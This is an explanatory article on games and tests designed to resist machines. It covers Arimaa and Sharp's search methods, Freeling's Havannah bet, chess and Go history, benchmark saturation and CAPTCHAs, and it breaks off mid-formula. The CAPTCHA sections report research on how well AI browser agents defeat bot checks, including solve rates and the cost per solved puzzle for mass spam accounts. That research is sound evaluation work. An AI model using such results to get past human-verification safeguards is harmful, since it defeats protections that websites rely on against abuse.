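# Tasks designed to stay hard for machines, and how long they lasted

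## What counts as a task built to resist machines

A machine-resistant task is a game, puzzle or exam whose designer expects people to manage it and computers to fail. Engineers, mathematicians and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have built such tasks since the late 1990s. Some wanted a board game that people could go on winning. Website owners wanted to keep automated programs out, and AI researchers wanted a benchmark that would last longer than a year. A designer's reason for expecting machines to struggle is the task's *theory of difficulty*. For example, Donald Green, a Yale professor, gave players of the board game Octi an enormous number of options on every turn, when they can move a piece, improve one or add a new one. According to *Challenges*, a page where the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) invites programmers to take up new games, Octi favours long-term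 planning and rules of thumb, which Green took to be human strengths.

### Chess, Go and a bet made in 1968

For decades people treated chess as the test of a thinking machine, although nobody invented it with computers in mind. In August 1968 David Levy, then the Scottish champion, won a friendly game against the Stanford AI professor John McCarthy at a party in Edinburgh. McCarthy replied that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy offered to bet £500 that it would not, and McCarthy and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, each took half the bet (Levy and Newborn, 1982, *The Levy Bet*).

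Levy won the bet. According to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*, he saw no point in a formal match until 1977, because no program was good enough, and then beat the program CHESS 4.7 in Toronto in 1978. His advantage over programs lasted until December 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0.

Deep Thought's builders went on to make Deep Blue at IBM. Before its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, Levy predicted that Kasparov could win all six games. Deep Blue won the first game, in February 1996, but lost the match 4–2. In May 1997 it won the rematch 3.5–2.5. IBM's own history of the machine, *Deep Blue*, attributes its strength to brute force, with 32 processors that together evaluated 200 million positions a second.

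Deep Blue won at chess without the wider intelligence that some people had expected a chess champion to have. The AI pioneer Allen Newell had argued in 1973 that chess involves planning, perception, memory and several kinds of learning, which is true of people. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that the mistake was to assume the same of machines. A person with those general abilities can learn chess, but a chess program needs none of them if fast search finds good moves. Chollet thought Deep Blue had taught researchers how to build a chess machine but very little about human thought. On his account, programmers can raise a system's skill at a known task without making it more general, either by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it more training data.

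Deep Blue's win prompted the engineer Omar Syed to design a game that would be hard for computers. He explained on the Arimaa website that he wanted to show how far computers still were from the intelligence people bring to strategy games. His game could be played with an ordinary chess set, and he offered $10,000 for a program that could clearly beat the best human players before 2020. He compared the prize to Levy's bet, which had drawn many programmers to chess. Chollet later addressed the same problem with ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be new to both the program and the people who wrote it.

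Go, the other famous board game in this history, was also merely unsolved. In 1997 the journalist George Johnson wrote that a program would need something like human intuition to play it decently, and that beating a champion would be a sign of AI becoming "as good as the real thing". Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told Johnson that this might take a hundred years or more. Nineteen years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading player Lee Sedol by four games to one. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), counted this as a decade early in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. When Johnson returned to the subject in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted that year, Hut admitted he had been "way off", and Johnson no longer thought that a win at Go meant what it had seemed to mean in 1997.

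Johnson and Hut also had a theory of what makes a game hard for computers, but they applied it to a game that already existed. Nobody chose the rules of Go to obstruct computers, so AlphaGo's win is evidence against the commentators' theory but little evidence about whether deliberate obstruction works. A designer who chooses every rule to resist machines, and publishes the reasons, comes closer to running an experiment.

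An old game also lacks a natural starting date, unlike a new test, which can be dated from its publication. If we count from 1957, when an IBM engineer wrote the first complete chess program, chess lasted forty years until Kasparov's defeat. If we count from Levy's bet, it lasted twenty-nine.

### What designers ask of a task

Most designers have aimed for tasks that are easy, or at least fair, for people, hard for machines, and simple to grade.

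The first two conflict more often than inventors expect. In *Creating computer-resistant chess variants*, Fritz Juhnke (2014) drew on experience as a two-time world champion of Arimaa to review several games whose inventors hoped to hold computers off. Juhnke warned that added complexity hurts people as well. Seirawan Chess gives each side two extra pieces, and the grandmaster who devised it expected programs to have trouble, but they still played it better than people. In Switch-Side Chain Chess, players can change sides during the game, which a program handles by flipping a single bit, while a human player has to rethink who owns what. Chess960 shuffles the starting position so that memorised openings are useless, but this hardly changed the balance between programs and people either. Juhnke wanted a game "hard for computers and easy for us", which requires widening the gap between the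 two, not just making the game more difficult.

"Easy" needs a looser meaning when the task is an exam for experts. Hardly anyone can do research mathematics, so for such an exam it can mean only that a specialist could answer the questions, given time.

Simple grading probably shapes these tasks as much as anything else, though it gets less discussion. Checkmate, a typed word or a single number leaves little room for dispute, and a computer can check thousands of answers overnight. But simple grading limits designers to tasks with a definite right answer or a definite end. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs ARC-AGI, concedes that its newest games have fixed rules and closed goals, and that the real world is messier.

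### Terms for reading a score

Many of the later tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems.

A *human baseline* is the score that a described group of people reached on the same task under stated conditions. The choice of group and conditions can change what the score means. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. A program that matches this baseline has therefore matched a typical successful player, which is a slightly higher standard than matching a typical person.

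The *harness* is the software around a model during a test. It determines the model's input, memory and tools, and it can affect the score more than the choice of model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one model in two harnesses. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. At a slightly lower setting, it scored 99.9% in that harness.

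*Contamination* means that test questions, or close copies, are present in a model's training data. For example, the benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can repair real software, but OpenAI reported that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had trained on the software projects involved. The usual defence is a *private test set*, a set of questions that the designer withholds from the public so that nobody can train on them.

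A *ceiling* is the highest score a test allows in practice. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect solver scores 95%. SWE-bench Verified also has a ceiling below 100%, because some of its automatic checks reject working fixes.

A test is *saturated* when it no longer separates the best systems because they score alike near its ceiling. The most systematic attempt to measure saturation is *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which examines 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, the paper divides the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models have equal scores and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. An index of 0.7 or more, which corresponds to a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors, counts as high.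 By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated.

That count depends on how the index treats test size. To stop very large tests from dominating, the index treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%. With the square root, the index is about 0.82, or highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions counted, it is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question across their whole sample, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. It is therefore safer to conclude that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated than that half of all benchmarks are saturated, and even the trend with age was modest.

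Another limitation of the index, which the paper acknowledges, is that it uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so five models stuck at 20% look as saturated as five at 98%. The paper calls the first case *stagnation*, and it can end abruptly when a new kind of model arrives. A high score is easier to interpret. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles, which leaves later models at most 2.5 points of improvement.

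Akhtar and colleagues also found that private tests were no less saturated than public ones. Only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help, but it is still a reason not to rely on secrecy alone.

### When a test has fallen

The *lifetime* of a test is the time from its publication until a system first meets the designer's stated bar or, if the designer stated none, the human baseline. The choice of bar can change the lifetime by years. For example, the end of human superiority at chess can reasonably be dated to 1996, when a computer first beat a reigning world champion in a single game at normal speed; to 1997, when a computer first won a match against one; or to 2006, when a champion and a program played the last major match, after which the result was no longer in doubt.

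Benchmarks have the same ambiguity. A first win can be an isolated success. Human level depends on which humans are the baseline, and saturation may come later, since models can pass that baseline and still differ clearly from one another. The result also depends on the harness. In the more generous of its two harnesses, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. Someone who accepts only the standard harness could fairly say that the games were still unbeaten that day.

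We measure how long each task lasted from the date the designer published the test to the first publicly documented result that met the bar under the designer's own conditions. We give separate dates for saturation and for any result that met the bar only under other conditions.

### The seven cases

Seven tests or families of tests meet three conditions: their designers said openly that machines would find them hard, their records are good enough to date, and they rest on different theories of what makes a task hard for machines.

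| Case | Why the designers expected machines to fail |
|---|---|
| Arimaa | Each turn offers too many moves for a program to search |
| CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that guard websites | People recognise distorted text and pictures better than programs do |
| Winograd schemas | Working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense |
| Humanity's Last Exam and similar tests | Leading models had already got the questions wrong |
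| FrontierMath | The problems are unpublished and take mathematicians hours or days |
| ARC-AGI | Every puzzle is new, so stored knowledge is little help |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Causing serious harm takes long chains of expert work |

The last row fits the first condition loosely, because people who test whether a model could, say, break into a company's network want to know when the task stops being hard, not to find one that stays hard forever. But a developer who calls a model safe because it failed such a test is relying on a theory of difficulty as much as Syed was.

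The conditions also bias the sample, so the seven well-documented cases will include too many tasks that attracted strong opposition, and probably too many defeats. Defeats are reported and dated, while a game may remain unbeaten simply because nobody plays it. Octi is a likely example. Juhnke thought people could still beat its best programs by accumulating small advantages in the quiet early phase, but doubted that this would be enough if programmers were still making a serious effort. In Juhnke's experience, an inventor's claim of resistance usually held only until someone made the effort to write a strong program.

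Surviving years of serious attempts doesn't guarantee that a task will stay hard for machines either. In February 2014, Juhnke made an exception for Arimaa, which had by then withstood more than a decade of attempts, some by people who had written champion chess or Go programs. A computer won the Arimaa challenge the following year.

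## Arimaa, a board game designed to defeat computer search

Omar Syed published Arimaa in late 2002, with rules simple enough for his son Aamir, who was four when Syed designed the game. Father and son then presented it to researchers in the ICGA's journal (Syed and Syed, 2003). Their target was any program that relies on "brute force tree search", which means trying out moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those.

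### How the game works

Two players, Gold and Silver, each have sixteen pieces on a chessboard. From strongest to weakest, the pieces are one elephant, one camel, two horses, two dogs, two cats and eight rabbits. Each player first arranges them in any order on the two nearest rows. A turn then consists of up to four steps, which the player can use on one piece or divide among several. Each step moves a piece one square forward, backward or sideways, except that rabbits can't move backward. Players usually win by getting a rabbit to the far row.

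A piece can use two steps to push or pull a weaker enemy piece next to it. It also freezes weaker enemy pieces beside it, so they can't move unless they have a friendly piece next to them. Four squares are traps, and a piece on a trap leaves the board as soon as no friendly piece stands beside it. Captures are hard to force because an elephant next to a trap protects every friendly piece that steps onto it, and no piece is strong enough to push the elephant away. David Wu, whose program later won Syed's prize, gave this explanation in his Harvard undergraduate thesis, *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa* (2011).

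### Why Syed expected programs to struggle

Syed's main argument was the number of possible moves. In chess, White has 20 possible first moves. According to the Arimaa website, an Arimaa player has 2,000 to 3,000 on the first turn after the setup, and 5,000 to 40,000 in the middle of the game. In *A Look at the Arimaa Branching Factor*, Brian Haskin (2006) counted the possible moves in 23,022 games from the site and found an average of 17,281 different moves per turn, which programmers call the *branching factor*. For chess it is about 35.

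A high branching factor alone would not have favoured people. Syed's first draft was roughly chess with four moves per turn. According to Juhnke, Syed dropped it because he concluded that such drastic changes to the board would make computers even more dominant. In the finished game, pieces move only one square at a time, so a plan usually still works after the opponent's next turn. Wu observed that top players needed to consider only two or three of the thousands of available moves.

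Syed also wanted to make the databases that chess programs rely on useless. One kind is the opening book, a library of good first moves. Each Arimaa player can set up their pieces in 64,864,800 ways, so nobody could compile a complete opening book for the game. Another is the endgame table, which lists perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left. Arimaa games often end with most of the pieces still on the board, so such a table would rarely apply.

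Finally, Syed thought that programs were good at tactics, the short sequences that win a piece or the game, but bad at judging which side had the better position when material was equal. So he designed Arimaa to make captures rare and position important.

The arguments about databases turned out to matter least. Taking away opening books made little difference, as with Chess960, and Wu's program Sharp won in 2015 although the opening was still a particularly weak part of its play. Programs were even strong in endgames without tables. Wu reported that by 2011 they often outplayed the top humans once many pieces were gone, because open boards produce the fast, multiple threats that search handles well. Wu identified the number of moves and the difficulty of judging a position as the two real obstacles.

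More abstract measures of difficulty don't explain Arimaa's resistance well. Wu estimated that Arimaa has about 10^43 possible positions, fewer than the 10^47 in chess. His estimate of the game tree, which counts the ways play can unfold, is much larger for Arimaa, at 10^402 against 10^123. Rin and Schipper (2024) proved in *Arimaa Is PSPACE-Hard* that on boards of arbitrary size, working out who can force a win is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable (polynomial) amount of memory. But the same is true of chess, and a program can beat people without playing perfectly.

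### What pruning does to the arithmetic

Syed estimated that a system using "only the look ahead approach" would not beat the best human player until at least 2020, even if hardware kept improving at the same rate. He added that advances in AI could shorten the wait significantly if they made programs play more like people.

For his calculation, he assumed 20,000 possible moves per turn. If each player takes two turns, there are 20,000^4, or 1.6 × 10^17, sequences to examine. A computer that evaluated a billion positions a second, five times as many as Deep Blue, would need 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years.

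No strong chess program examines every sequence, however. The standard shortcut is *alpha-beta pruning*. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it at least an even position. It tries a second move, and the search shows that one of the opponent's replies captures a horse without losing a piece in return. The program can reject the second move without checking the other 19,999 replies, because that one reply already makes it worse than the first. The result is the same as if the program had examined every sequence.

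How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries moves. If it starts with the worst ones, it saves nothing. If it always happens to try the best move first, a search d turns deep with b moves per turn has to evaluate only

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

final positions, where the brackets mean rounding d/2 up and down. For Syed's example of four turns, that comes to about 2 × 20,000^2, or 8 × 10^8. His imaginary computer would finish in 0.8 seconds.

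Syed knew about pruning and mentioned it right after his calculation. He judged that the number of remaining positions would still make a deep search extremely difficult. For the programs of the time he was right. Perfect ordering is only a limiting case, because a program that always knew the best move wouldn't have to search at all. Real computers were also far slower than the imaginary one. David Fotland (2006), in *Building a World-Champion Arimaa Program*, reported that his program Bomb searched 200,000 to 250,000 positions a second on an ordinary PC. At that speed even the perfectly ordered search would take nearly an hour. (The comparison is rough, because Bomb counted positions after single steps, not whole turns.)

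Fotland thought a program had to search at least five turns ahead to compete with strong players. Even with perfect move ordering, that means 8 × 10^12 positions, which would take more than two hours at a billion positions per second. In 2011, programs with a minute or two per turn could search every move at most three turns deep. So a winning program would need very good move ordering and would have to spend less time on moves that looked bad, at some risk of missing a good one.

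### Eleven years of human wins

For a few months in 2003, Arimaa seemed to have already failed as a challenge for computers. Fotland began writing his Arimaa program, Bomb, in February, starting from an old chess program of his, and by May it was the highest-rated player on the Arimaa website. He considered the game harder for computers than chess but much easier than Go, and noted that because it was new, "people are not very good at it yet".

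Fotland stopped work on Bomb over the summer. By September, human players had become much stronger. They no longer blundered pieces, and they had discovered several new strategic ideas. Fotland worked on Bomb until the end of December but didn't catch up. In February 2004 Syed himself played it in the first Challenge match and won 8–0, as recorded in ICGA's *Arimaa Computer Championship Challenge 2004*. The games averaged about 55 moves, compared with a typical 30 to 40, and Fotland wrote that none of them was easy. Players later found a way to immobilise Bomb's elephant permanently by sacrificing one piece.

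Fotland's point about inexperience makes any early verdict on a new game less reliable. Bomb led in May 2003 more because nobody had yet learned to play well than because of the rules. Juhnke argued that people could recover only because Arimaa had strategy left to discover, and that without it the claim of computer resistance would have failed within months.

The same caution applies to Sharp's win, because its opponents had about twelve years of accumulated knowledge to draw on, while Kasparov had centuries of chess. Wu said in the Harvard engineering school's *Alumni profile* that players were still refining their strategy and that there was "a substantial chance" of a human getting back to the top. But human players had been improving all along, so Sharp had to overtake much better players than those Bomb had been ahead of in 2003.

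Syed wanted better software, not faster machines, to decide the contest, so the 2004 Arimaa rules required the program to run on a standard computer costing no more than about $1,000. Under later rules, the year's best program had to beat three chosen players in at least three games each. The yearly scores on the Arimaa website add up to 82 human wins in 97 games from 2004 to 2014. Programs did best in 2010 and 2012, winning three of nine games each year. In 2014 they lost 7–2, the same score as in 2009.

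Those scores alone were not enough to predict the next result, but ratings were a little more informative. In early 2011 Wu estimated that the best programs were about 300 points behind the best people on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. A player with a 300-point lead wins about 85% of games. Wu expected steady innovation to close the gap in "one or two decades", but his own program closed it in four years.

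### How Sharp narrowed the search

Wu first entered Sharp in 2008. *Designing a Winning Arimaa Program* (Wu, 2015) describes Sharp as having the same basic design as a strong chess program, with an alpha-beta search and a function that scores the position at the end of each line. Most of the important additions helped it find the few good moves among thousands of useless ones.

To rank the moves available in the position on the board, Sharp used a *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard way of rating competitors from the results of their contests. Each competitor i has a strength γ_i, and the probability that i beats j is

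P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

Wu treated each position in an expert's game as a contest among all the legal moves, won by the move the expert played. Most moves in a new position have no history of their own, so the model learns strengths for their features instead, such as capturing a horse or moving a silver horse to a particular square. A move's strength, γ(m), is the product of the strengths of its features. The estimated probability that an expert would play it is

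P(m) = γ(m) / Σ γ(k)

where the sum runs over every legal move k. For example, a move with two features of strengths 3 and 2 has a strength of 6. If its only rival had a strength of 2, the model would give it a probability of 6/8, or 75%.

Wu trained the model, which used several thousand features, on several thousand games by highly rated players and tested it on 21,000 other positions, which had an average of 16,567 legal moves. The model ranked the expert's move first only 15% of the time, but put it in the top 1%, or about 166 moves, 81% of the time, and in the top 20% more than 99% of the time. This ordering was good enough for Sharp to search moves beyond the first 10% less deeply, with little danger of overlooking a good one.

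The model took about a tenth of a second to rank the moves in one position. That was fast enough for Sharp to use it once per turn, but too slow to use at the many positions it reached during the search.

Wu solved this in 2015 with what he called tactical move generators. This code directly produces promising kinds of moves, such as pushing an enemy piece near a trap, defending a weak trap or freeing a threatened piece, instead of listing thousands of moves and then ranking them. Wu looked for positions where Sharp was missing a critical expert move, wrote a generator by hand for that type of move, trimmed it until it no longer added too many others, and went on to the next type. He didn't try to reproduce every expert move, because in quiet positions many moves are about equally good.

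The generators produced about 3% of the legal moves. On average, the best of these recovered about 97% of the difference in value between the expert's move and passing. Those values came from Sharp's own quick search, so the 97% figure doesn't account for errors in that search's evaluations. Game results are better evidence, and in games against an earlier version of Sharp, adding the generators immediately gained it 80 Elo points, more than any other single change to the search in several years.

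Another change was in how Sharp searched the four steps of a turn. A program can treat the whole turn as one move, which gives it 10,000 or more options to consider. It can also search step by step, as most strong programs did, with only about 30 options each time. But if a promising four-step move fails, a step-by-step search has to examine every other move that starts with the same step before it can try a better one. From 2014 Sharp used a hybrid in which one list contained both single steps and complete moves of up to four steps. It could try the promising moves whole and at full depth. Each ordinary step reduced the search depth by one step, so a turn made up entirely of ordinary steps could be searched four steps, or one full turn, less deeply.

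Sharp also needed a way to judge who was ahead in a quiet position, so Wu wrote thousands of lines of evaluation code with hundreds of numbers in it. He tested each change in at least several hundred games against older versions. The biggest gain, nearly 80 points, came from adding a principle human players had long known, that a piece belongs near the enemy pieces it can most efficiently beat. A penalty for crowding strong pieces into one part of the board added about 35. Much of the remaining progress came from faster code and many small refinements.

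Sharp gained about 600 Elo points in two years, measured in fast games against its own older versions. On the Arimaa website, at two minutes per move, the 2015 version was rated 370 points above the 2012 one. That is still a big improvement, and most of it came in the last year.

In 2015 Sharp won 18 games in a row against other programs and scored 28–2 in the screening games against people. It then won the Challenge 7–2 on April 18, and Wu received $12,000. Its opponents there included Mathew Brown and Jean Daligault, who finished first and third in that year's human world championship, according to the Arimaa website.

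Nine games are a small sample, and if the two sides had been equally strong, the program would still have scored 7–2 or better about 9% of the time. Wu thought the program had probably needed some luck, and wrote that there was still "a small way to go" before a program clearly dominated the best people. But the ICGA journal's editors, in a passage that Rin and Schipper quote, placed Arimaa among the games in which computers outperform the best human players. Either way, Sharp had met Syed's conditions almost five years before the deadline.

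### Did Arimaa produce a new method?

Syed wanted the prize to draw researchers away from look-ahead and towards "radically different" approaches, and the 2004 rules mentioned pattern recognition, machine learning and neural networks among the fields that might benefit. But every program that won the annual computer championship was a chess-style searcher, as was the program that finally beat the human players. One of the more radical attempts, by a researcher named Trippen, used patterns and plans to pick as few as five moves per position. It beat several weak programs but never became a serious contender.

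Syed arguably got part of what he wanted. Sharp used machine learning to derive its first ranking of moves from human games, although Wu described the technique as a form of logistic regression, a much older statistical method. Like human players, Sharp also concentrated its search on a few candidate moves. It didn't strictly refute Syed's estimate, because that covered only systems that relied on look-ahead alone.

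But on that reading, the estimate would have applied to hardly any serious competitor, because Deep Blue's successors in chess also combined search with knowledge of which moves and positions were good. Syed had expected the number of possible moves to defeat this whole style of program. It defeated only the versions that existed in 2002, which programmers then spent twelve years improving. Wu wrote that after 2009, steady progress had made it "a good bet" that the traditional approach would eventually be enough.

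### Freeling's bet on Havannah

Programmers did use a new method to win a similar bet from the same year. Christian Freeling, a Dutch game inventor, claimed that his game Havannah was too difficult for computers. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he made the bet in an open letter in the Fall/Winter 2002 issue of *Abstract Games* magazine. He wagered €1,000 that within ten years no program would win even one game out of ten against him on the large board.

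Havannah has a hexagonal board, and the large version has ten cells along each side, or 271 in all. Players take turns placing a stone on an empty cell, and the stones never move. The winner is the first to complete a closed ring, a bridge between two corners or a fork that joins three sides. Players have at most 271 choices per turn, far fewer than in Arimaa, but it is hard to write a function that estimates who is ahead.

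Freeling played the match on October 15–19, 2012, against three programs called Castro, Lajkonik and Wanderer. He won 7–3, according to MindSports, a website devoted to his games, but that score lost him the bet. He could perhaps have objected that the match was played too late, since MindSports traces his claim to the summer of 2002 and igGameCenter, the site that hosted the games, gives the deadline as the summer of 2012. The programmers still received their €1,000.

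The programs that beat Freeling all used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which MindSports says emerged several years after he made the bet and had shown promise in Go. The method plays many partly random games to the end, counts who wins, and tries the moves that have done well more often. It doesn't need hand-written rules for judging a position.

Two researchers had independently tried the same method in Arimaa by 2009, with poor results. According to Wu's thesis, random play made an extra rabbit look more valuable than an elephant, because the extra rabbit raised the chance that one would reach the far row by accident. A straightforward version played barely better than a program that moved at random. Wu's explanation was that a good Arimaa position often depends on a piece staying where it is, such as an elephant guarding a trap, and random moves quickly ruin it. In Havannah, stones stay where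 they are placed, which is probably one reason random games were a better guide there.

The two bets also set very different standards. Freeling would lose his after a single defeat, while Syed's prize required a program to beat three strong players. A program would have met Freeling's standard at Arimaa in 2005, when it won one game out of eight, but no program had met Syed's standard at Havannah by the time Freeling lost his money.

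## CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website gives visitors to find out whether they are people or programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Syed designed Arimaa to show that people were still better than computers at something. The inventors of the CAPTCHA wanted to use that kind of advantage to keep programs out.

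In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote programs that voted for their own school thousands of times, and MIT students responded with their own program the next day. MIT won with 21,156 votes, 124 more than Carnegie Mellon, and no other school reached 1,000. In 2003 von Ahn, Blum and colleagues used the episode in *CAPTCHA* to explain why websites needed a test that only people could pass. By then Yahoo was using one of their designs, a distorted word that visitors had to type, to stop programs from opening free email accounts in bulk.

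### A test modelled on cryptography

Von Ahn and colleagues counted the human brain as a program, so in their view nobody can prove that a program will never pass a test that people pass. Cryptographers face a similar difficulty, because nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard. They state that as an assumption, then prove that breaking a particular system would show that the assumption is false. The 2003 paper does the same with an unsolved AI problem in place of factoring.

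It needs three definitions:

- An AI problem consists of a set of questions, a rule for drawing them at random and the right answers, which some people must be able to give. The problem is *(δ, τ)-hard* if no current program answers correctly with probability at least δ within time τ, and AI researchers agree that such a program is hard to write.
- A test is *(α, β)-human executable* if at least a fraction α of people pass it with probability greater than β.
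- An *(α, β, η)-CAPTCHA* is a human-executable test with one more property. Anyone who has a program that passes with probability greater than η can use it to solve a hard AI problem.

For example, if α = 0.9, β = 0.95 and η = 0.1, nine in ten people would pass more than 95% of the time, and a program that passed more than 10% of the time would be an advance in AI.

This led to what the paper calls a win-win situation. Either the CAPTCHA stays unbroken and websites can use it to tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and solves a useful AI problem. For instance, a program that recognises distorted copies of pictures or songs could help copyright owners find them online. The hope was that attackers would end up doing AI research, and the paper cited chess as a precisely stated problem that researchers had eventually solved.

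The definition also allows an attacker to know everything about the test except the random choices behind each puzzle. A secret stock of questions would not be a CAPTCHA in this sense, because anyone who obtained it could pass without advancing AI. Many later AI benchmarks rely on this kind of secrecy by keeping their test sets private.

A problem counts as "hard" here only if experts agree at the time that it is. The paper acknowledges that many AI researchers expected every such problem to be solved eventually, but argues that the 1024-bit numbers used in encryption would be factored one day too. It adds that a CAPTCHA has to resist attack only for the short time a visitor takes to answer, whereas an encrypted message may have to stay secret for years.

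### From distorted words to mouse movements

Programs could soon read Yahoo's distorted words. The Carnegie Mellon team had made its first proposals in 2000, and by 2002 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had a program that passed Yahoo's test about 80% of the time. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *MCA-Bench*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, separately on each of 20 types of CAPTCHA. It read distorted words correctly 98.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for people. It solved only 32.0% of another type of text puzzle, compared with 92.0% for people, probably because the model is small. In a 2026 test of eight larger models, four transcribed every text puzzle correctly.

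Once programs could solve text puzzles, websites turned to photographs and asked visitors to pick out, for example, every picture that shows an animal. Programs trained on public collections of pictures eventually solved Asirra, an early version from 2007. In MCA-Bench, the small model solved puzzles with a grid of nine pictures 96.0% of the time, and people solved them 88.0% of the time. Websites then added puzzles that require reasoning or manipulation, such as rotating an object until it matches another.

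Some websites also score visitors' behaviour, based on how they move the mouse, how long each action takes and whether the movements look human. A website that keeps its scoring rules secret does not meet the 2003 paper's requirement that the test be public.

Song, Su and colleagues (2026), in *HLL*, measured how much such checks can add. They gave eight models ten kinds of interactive puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 90.0% on uncluttered pages and 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzles. For eight kinds, a stricter version also checked whether the recorded clicks and drags fitted a real attempt to solve the puzzle. On these eight, Opus 4.6 fell from 88.0% to 23.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 45.0%. The main results include no human baseline, so they don't show how many people the same checks would turn away.

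### Browser agents in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 general-purpose models could operate a web browser by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them on 20 types of puzzle, such as adding up dice, sliding a jigsaw piece into place or clicking icons in a given order. It left out distorted text and simple image recognition as too easy. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 4,000 new test puzzles of the same 20 types.

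Two other teams designed new puzzles to stop these agents. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes 27 types of puzzle, which involve shadows, mirrors, folding boxes or objects that appear only over time. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses three-second videos of moving dots. Any single frame looks like noise, but when the video plays, people see a word, a rotating object or a person performing an action. They then choose the answer from six options.

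| Benchmark | Date | Strongest models tested | People | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld | May 2025 | o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93.3% | 40.0% |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | February 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 5.9% |
| CaptchaArena | September 2026 | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 | 94.1% | 69.2% |
| Motion puzzles | September 2026 | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.6% | 20.8% |

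Models improved quickly on the older puzzle types. In May 2025, only two of the nine models solved any "Bingo" puzzles, in which the player swaps two pictures to complete a row. By February 2026, Liu and colleagues found that leading models solved 80–90% of them. The rise from 40.0% to 69.2% across all 20 types also suggests improvement, but the comparison is rough because the puzzles were new, the agents controlled the browser differently, and in 2025 each agent had faced each type only once. The human figure of 94.1% comes from only two people.

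Scores on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs are low partly because the team kept a puzzle type only if Gemini 3 Flash passed less than 30% of a trial set and people passed more than 90%. But Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which weren't used in the selection, also did badly, scoring 3.0% and 1.3%. Extra reasoning raised Gemini 3 Flash's score only from 0.6% to 3.2%.

Liu and colleagues also argued that attacks on their puzzles would be ruinously expensive. Testing GPT-5.2 cost $3,122, which supports their argument, but testing Gemini 3 Flash cost only $6.50. Gemini 3 Flash solved 3.2% of the 519 puzzles, so each solved puzzle cost about 40 cents. That may be too much for someone who wants a million spam accounts, but not for someone who wants one valuable account.

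In the motion study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 68.0% when the researchers removed the moving background and kept everything else the same. So the agents could use the page and recognise many of the targets, but couldn't separate them from the background. Ten models running in a widely used browser-agent framework scored between 13.8% and 16.8%, while guessing would give 16.7%. The 20.8% in the table comes from GPT-5.4 with its own computer-use tools. The paper explicitly does not claim that machines will never manage the task. It tested only general-purpose agents, not a program written specially for these videos, though a specially written program did beat Yahoo's test.

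None of these studies tested newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the largest gaps they found may already be out of date. One anecdote suggests that real CAPTCHAs still gave strong models trouble in September 2026. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a transcript that Anthropic released of a Claude model so capable that the company restricts access to it. The model had to find the shape that didn't match the others, and it kept expressing doubt about its answers until the puzzle expired.

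### Did broken CAPTCHAs advance AI?

Yahoo's case partly supports the win-win argument. Mori and Malik said their program was significant progress in text recognition generally, and von Ahn and colleagues welcomed it as the sort of research they had hoped to provoke. But they also noted that nobody had proved a program able to read Yahoo's words could read words distorted in other ways. An attacker might have found a weakness in one website's puzzle without learning much about reading.

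Even a proof can promise less than it seems to. In one of the paper's designs, MATCHA, the website shows two pictures and the visitor says whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose the website draws its pictures from a collection of N, and a program passes with probability η. The paper proves that this program can be used to find the original of a distorted picture with probability at least

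η / (1 + 2N(1 − η))

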